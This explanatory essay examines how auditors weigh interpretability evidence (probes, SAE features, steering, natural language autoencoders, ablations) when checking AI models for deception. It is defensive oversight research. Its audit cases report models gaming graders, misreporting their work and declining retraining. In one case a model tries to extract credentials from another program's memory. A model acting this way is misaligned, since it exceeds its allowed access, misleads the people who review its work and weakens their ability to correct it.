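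These are repairs to a measuring instrument, so they don't require evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. Causal evidence might still help a company choose a probe that will last. In Duan's tests the refusal probe was the most durable, with large drops in performance in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for a probe that detects personal information. Refusal is also the standard example of a behaviour that one direction can both detect and control. Galeone and colleagues note that work from 2024 found that removing the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts also stops refusals. But Duan's refusal probe started with the highest AUROC of the four, 0.993 against 0.848 for personal information, so it may have lasted because the two kinds of prompt were so far apart to begin with.

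## What an auditor may conclude when the evidence conflicts

AI companies now use interpretability to audit their own models before release, and the evidence conflicts there too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes several cases. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it was skilled at hacking. The company's researchers used SAE features, probes and steering to study the internals of early versions, which they believe misbehaved more than the final one.

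### A feature that marks a behaviour and can stop it

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user objected that it had done so before. The model then looked for credentials in files and running programs, and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. An SAE feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off during the session and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

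Anthropic's researchers sampled new continuations of the session while steering along this feature's direction. Contrary to what one would expect, moderate amplification made the search for credentials less common, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. Suppressing the feature also made the search less common, but the model did not refuse. It worked on the task by ordinary means and never considered looking for credentials. In some other sessions, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and only stronger amplification led to refusals.

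Anthropic suggests that the feature has a *dual role*, representing both the risky action and the fact that such actions are bad. Weak activation makes the idea more available, so the model is more likely to act on it. Strong activation brings in the negative connotation, which triggers a refusal. As an invented example of how this could work, let f be the feature's activation, and suppose the model chooses the option with the highest score.

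| f | Ordinary method (score 1) | Search for credentials (score 2f) | Refuse (score f²) | Course taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary method |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Search |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 | Refuse |

If f is normally 1, a large enough change in either direction stops the search. Both effects are real, but an auditor who only suppressed the feature would conclude that it promotes the search, and one who only amplified it would conclude that it prevents the search.

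The evidence for these effects is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", which fits the explanation. But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so the feature has little in common with any of them. Amplification may also push the feature beyond its usual range, in which case the refusals could be an artefact.

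Reading and steering agreed better on destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Steering with directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while directions for frustration and paranoia did the opposite. Without steering, the positive-emotion directions were on average more active before destructive actions than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think. An auditor is unlikely to guess from the name "peaceful" that the direction is a warning sign, and so needs to test what a reading predicts.

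Anthropic's researchers also tried to explain how misbehaviour had changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during this stage, but found no clear relationship between a feature's causal effect and how much its activation had risen or fallen. An auditor who has steered with a feature in an early version therefore has to repeat the experiment on the version the company plans to release.

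### Putting activations into words

The audit also used a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only this text and tries to recover the activation, producing an estimate ĥ. Together they form a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which is trained to minimise

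error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The quality of the reconstruction is

share recovered = 1 − error / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The two copies first learn from summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

This procedure does not directly reward the verbaliser for accuracy, and its explanations do contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, it produced the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading. There is no record against which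 to check a claim that the model suspects something.

The researchers therefore looked for independent evidence. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

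In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much different SAE features contributed to the answer. A feature for "ends in 91", which was active before the calculator ran, had a larger estimated contribution than one for "ends in 92".

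They also tested explanations by editing them. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Let Δ be the edited reconstruction minus the original one. They then steered the model at the line break:

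h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the method worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model.

A second experiment deals with the objection that the steering may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. This result is good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

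### Does the model treat the audit as a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so auditors look for signs of recognition in its activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not know whether Opus 4.6 really thought a conversation was an evaluation, so they changed conditions that should make it more or less suspicious. They read explanations for 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being evaluated if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Steering towards or away from evaluation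 awareness moved the rate in the expected direction on all 6 evaluations tested. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

These results support using NLAs to compare one test with another, but they do not show that a rate of 20 per cent means the model was suspicious in a fifth of cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, apparently because the passages where it did so fell outside the 50 tokens examined.

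Anthropic compared two readouts of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The first was the verbaliser, which Anthropic applied just before each of the model's replies in simulated audits. It showed evaluation awareness, usually unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of turns, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed it. The second readout was a probe. To make it, Anthropic averaged the model's activations on descriptions of a situation, with and without a statement that the situation was a test, and subtracted the average without the statement from the average with it.

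The two readouts were only weakly correlated. Anthropic calls the probe noisy and has more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. In one of these, the model was playing a shopping assistant for an illegal online market and refused to help buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described a safety evaluation. This agreement between methods is reassuring if they tend to make different mistakes, but it doesn't show how many cases both missed, or which method to trust when only one flags a transcript.

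Anthropic then tested whether these representations affected behaviour by subtracting each of three directions, associated with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Researchers did this at every layer, about as strongly as they could without damaging the model's output. The model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase came from helping people with harmful requests, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

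The subtraction may have had only small effects on deception because the model behaves honestly whether or not it recognises a test, or because enough evaluation awareness remained to keep it honest. Subtracting similar directions in Opus 4.6 did reduce the awareness that NLAs detected, which gives the first explanation some support. That support is weak because Opus 4.6 is a different model and the intervention had limited strength, so an auditor should not report that evaluation awareness has no effect on deception.

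### Awareness of being graded

A model may also learn to satisfy whatever scores its answers during training. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead an automatic checker, though the model had not written anything to that effect.

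In another episode, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify. The verbaliser's explanations mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens, but no sparse autoencoder feature for grading was active. Anthropic trusted the explanations because they mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. Its researchers did not test whether the apparent awareness of grading had influenced the model's behaviour.

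They ran such a test on a version of a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports unspoken awareness of graders mainly in coding tasks where the model could exploit the grader. Probes were more active on the transcripts that NLAs had flagged, but SAEs again detected nothing. When the researchers steered against grader awareness, the model's training reward fell, and it less often drew attention to its own good conduct, announced that it had followed instructions or presented minor decisions as judgement calls. The content of its solutions seemed largely unaffected, although the researchers did not measure this.

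So the awareness that NLAs and probes detected probably does influence behaviour, but the demonstrated influence is mostly on presentation. In another experiment, rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use made the same habits less common but reduced NLA-measured awareness only modestly, so other aspects of the prompts must also contribute to these habits. Anthropic also notes that it did not run the most direct test for harm, which would be to steer *towards* grader awareness and look for more cheating.

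Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on readings of activations for this part of the audit. A Claude-based investigator used an NLA to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations seemed to represent, mostly in transcripts from an early version that had already raised concern. In one transcript, the model claimed to have run a simulation that it had no tools to run, and the NLA's explanations at those tokens described an invented result. The investigator also found that the model seemed aware of breaking rules while describing the action as routine.

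Anthropic did not regard these findings as signs of significant misalignment, partly because earlier models had shown similar patterns. The similarity shows the problem is not new, but it is reassuring only if the patterns were harmless in those models. The invented simulation is easier to assess because the transcript shows that the claim was false. The reading indicates that the model may also have represented the claim as false at the time.

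### The size of a reading and the size of an effect

Even when a reading and an intervention point the same way, a larger change in the reading may not mean a larger effect on behaviour. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested this with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates an activation from the middle of a network into a ranking of words. It uses the average effect that a small change at a layer has on the final activation:

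J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

reading = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation step.

Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that paired languages with symbols, such as Japanese with K and Swedish with V, then asked for the symbol of the passage's language. The model had to identify the language first. Mazaheri then patched in activations from a prompt with a passage in a different language. If a patch changes the language from Japanese to Swedish and the model then uses the table normally, it should answer V.

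Mazaheri compared three patches at layer 39, which replaced the whole residual stream, the output of the layer's attention heads, or the output of one head. The reading was scored by

score = −log₁₀(1 + number of words ranked above the new language)

All three patches raised this score by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83. An increase of 1.7 means that about one-fiftieth as many words rank above the new language. But the new symbol's lead over the other wrong answers rose by 2.56 with the residual-stream patch and by only 0.44 and 0.35 with the other two. The residual-stream patch switched the answer as predicted in 29 of 80 trials, the attention patch in one, and the single-head patch in none.

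When Mazaheri removed the new language's lens direction from the patched residual stream, the predicted answer became 19 to 46 per cent less common. Removing a random direction of matched size had almost no effect. So the lens direction carries part of the signal that changes the answer, but the strength of the lens reading doesn't show how much a component contributes. This comparison comes from one layer of one model, but that is enough to show that an auditor cannot safely rank suspicious components by how much they move a readout.

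### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor gives the claim "this component drives deception" a 10 per cent chance of being true before any tests. A probe then finds a signal for deception in the component. Such probes find a signal in 80 per cent of components that drive deception and 20 per cent of those that don't, so the probe's result has a *likelihood ratio* of four, meaning it is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

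Next, she ablates the component and the model deceives as often as before. If the component is unused, a null result has a probability of 0.95. If the component drives deception, the probability depends on how often the rest of the network compensates. Let it be 0.5 if self-repair is common and 0.05 if there is none. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and Bayes' rule gives

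final odds = prior odds × probe's ratio × ablation's ratio

With common self-repair,

final odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × 4 × (0.50 / 0.95) = 0.234

probability = 0.234 / 1.234 = 19%

| Evidence | Self-repair common | No self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | 10% |
| After the probe finds a signal | 31% | 31% |
| After the probe and a null ablation | 19% | 2% |
| After the probe and an ablation that reduces deception | 82% | 89% |

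If self-repair is common, the auditor should still be more suspicious after the null result than she was before any tests. Without self-repair, the ablation result far outweighs the probe result. The two results cancel when a component that drives deception has about a 24 per cent chance of producing a null result, since 0.95 divided by 4 is about 0.24. Much of the argument over whether to trust the probe or the ablation is therefore about this probability, which researchers can estimate by ablating components whose roles they already know.

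The strength of the evidence from a positive ablation depends just as much on its controls. If self-repair is common and ablating an unused component disturbs the model enough to reduce deception 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, the 82 per cent in the last row falls to 53.

The calculation assumes that the probe and ablation results are independent once we know whether the component drives deception. Redundancy could violate this assumption, because a signal with several copies may be easy to read and hard to remove. Suppose half of the components that drive deception have backups. Among the components that drive deception, the probe finds a signal in all of those with backups and 60 per cent of those without, while ablation gives a null result for 95 per cent of those with backups and 5 per cent of those without. The average rates are the same as before, but the 19 per cent rises to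 22 per cent.

The auditor would make a more serious mistake by treating repeated ablations as independent. Five null results on similar prompts would then appear to reduce the probability from 31 per cent to below 2, even if self-repair is common. But if the same backups compensate every time, the last four results add almost no evidence. She would learn more by ablating the component again while holding later components at their normal outputs. If only one in ten of the deceptive components that showed no effect in the first test would also show none in this one, a second null result would reduce the probability from 19 per cent to about 2.

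The auditor also has to consider possibilities that the calculation leaves out, such as a component that contributes to deception only on some prompts or one that reduces it.

### Raising an alarm

Whether 19 per cent is high enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. An auditor should act if

probability > cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

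Suppose missing a deceptive mechanism is 20 times as bad as investigating needlessly. The auditor should then investigate when the probability of a deceptive mechanism is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so she should investigate at 19 per cent but not at 2 per cent.

An observation that predicts misbehaviour can be enough for an alarm, even if it has the wrong label. While auditing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a probe for boredom had flagged a transcript in which the model found a finished solution in a project's history, used it and didn't tell the user. The flag was useful because someone could read the transcript and see what had happened.

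The main difficulty is false alarms. In ordinary coding sessions, the verbaliser detected evaluation awareness in about 0.26 per cent of turns. If all of these detections were mistakes, a million turns would produce about 2,600 false alarms. The content of a reading can also cause needless alarm. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything, while the NLA described it as weighing sabotage. Anthropic warns that the subject of the conversation may have prompted this description.

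This is a good reason to set a higher threshold or check the transcript before escalating, but not to wait for a successful ablation, because self-repair is common and many real mechanisms would fail that test. The auditor can reduce false alarms with less effort by requiring a second kind of reading to agree, although two weakly correlated methods will miss more cases if both must flag them.

### Giving an all-clear

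Clearing a component requires much stronger evidence. If wrongly clearing it would be 200 times as bad as continuing to investigate, the probability that it drives deception has to be below about 0.5 per cent. Even the 2 per cent in the example without self-repair is too high. Clearing a whole model is harder still. If it had 50 suspicious components, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of driving deception, the chance that at least one did would be 64 per cent.

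For this decision, the auditor should require evidence from weights, activations and interventions to agree, and should have evidence that her tests would have detected a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how to get such evidence. They gave automated auditors a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Auditors with an NLA could identify the underlying cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, whereas the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits that came from exploiting it. An auditor who read only the later layer could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the scoring system at all.

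Auditors who can find planted misbehaviour may still miss misbehaviour that arises by itself. A developer could object that researchers have fully explained very few components, so auditors who insist on complete agreement may never clear a model, and companies will make release decisions without them.

Given this objection, it is unreasonable to demand a complete all-clear, but it is still reasonable to ask for strong evidence. The auditor can give a narrower all-clear that specifies the behaviour, prompts and model version she tested, and the smallest effect she could have detected. She might report that removing a component and freezing its likely backups changed the rate of deception by less than 2 percentage points on 1,000 prompts. A company may still decide to release the model because it behaved well in other tests, but it should then cite those tests as its justification and not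 present a null ablation as if it had ruled out a hidden mechanism.

### Repairing a mechanism

Someone repairing a model needs to know what will happen when she changes it, and intervention evidence addresses this directly. After the null ablation in the example, there may be a 19 per cent chance that the component helps to drive deception, but removing it alone is a poor repair because the model deceived as often without it on the prompts tested. The direction the probe reads may be no better as a target. Even an ablation that reduces deception needs matched controls.

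The "unsafe and risky code" feature shows why a successful intervention may still be a bad repair. Suppressing the feature stopped the search for credentials in one session, but suppressing it permanently might also remove a representation that leads the model to refuse dangerous requests elsewhere. Amplifying it could increase misbehaviour, as moderate amplification did in some sessions. The developer therefore needs results from the version that will be released, at several intervention strengths and in many situations.

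A deeper objection is that repairs may be best made in the training data. The NLA readings of Opus 4.6 helped researchers find the mismatched translations behind its language switching without first identifying a component to remove. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes had more success explaining misbehaviour by searching the training data for key phrases than by tracing it to particular features. Observation can therefore contribute more to a repair than ablation, but it cannot establish that the repair works. The developer still has to retrain the model on corrected data, measure the behaviour again and recheck any probes she plans to keep.
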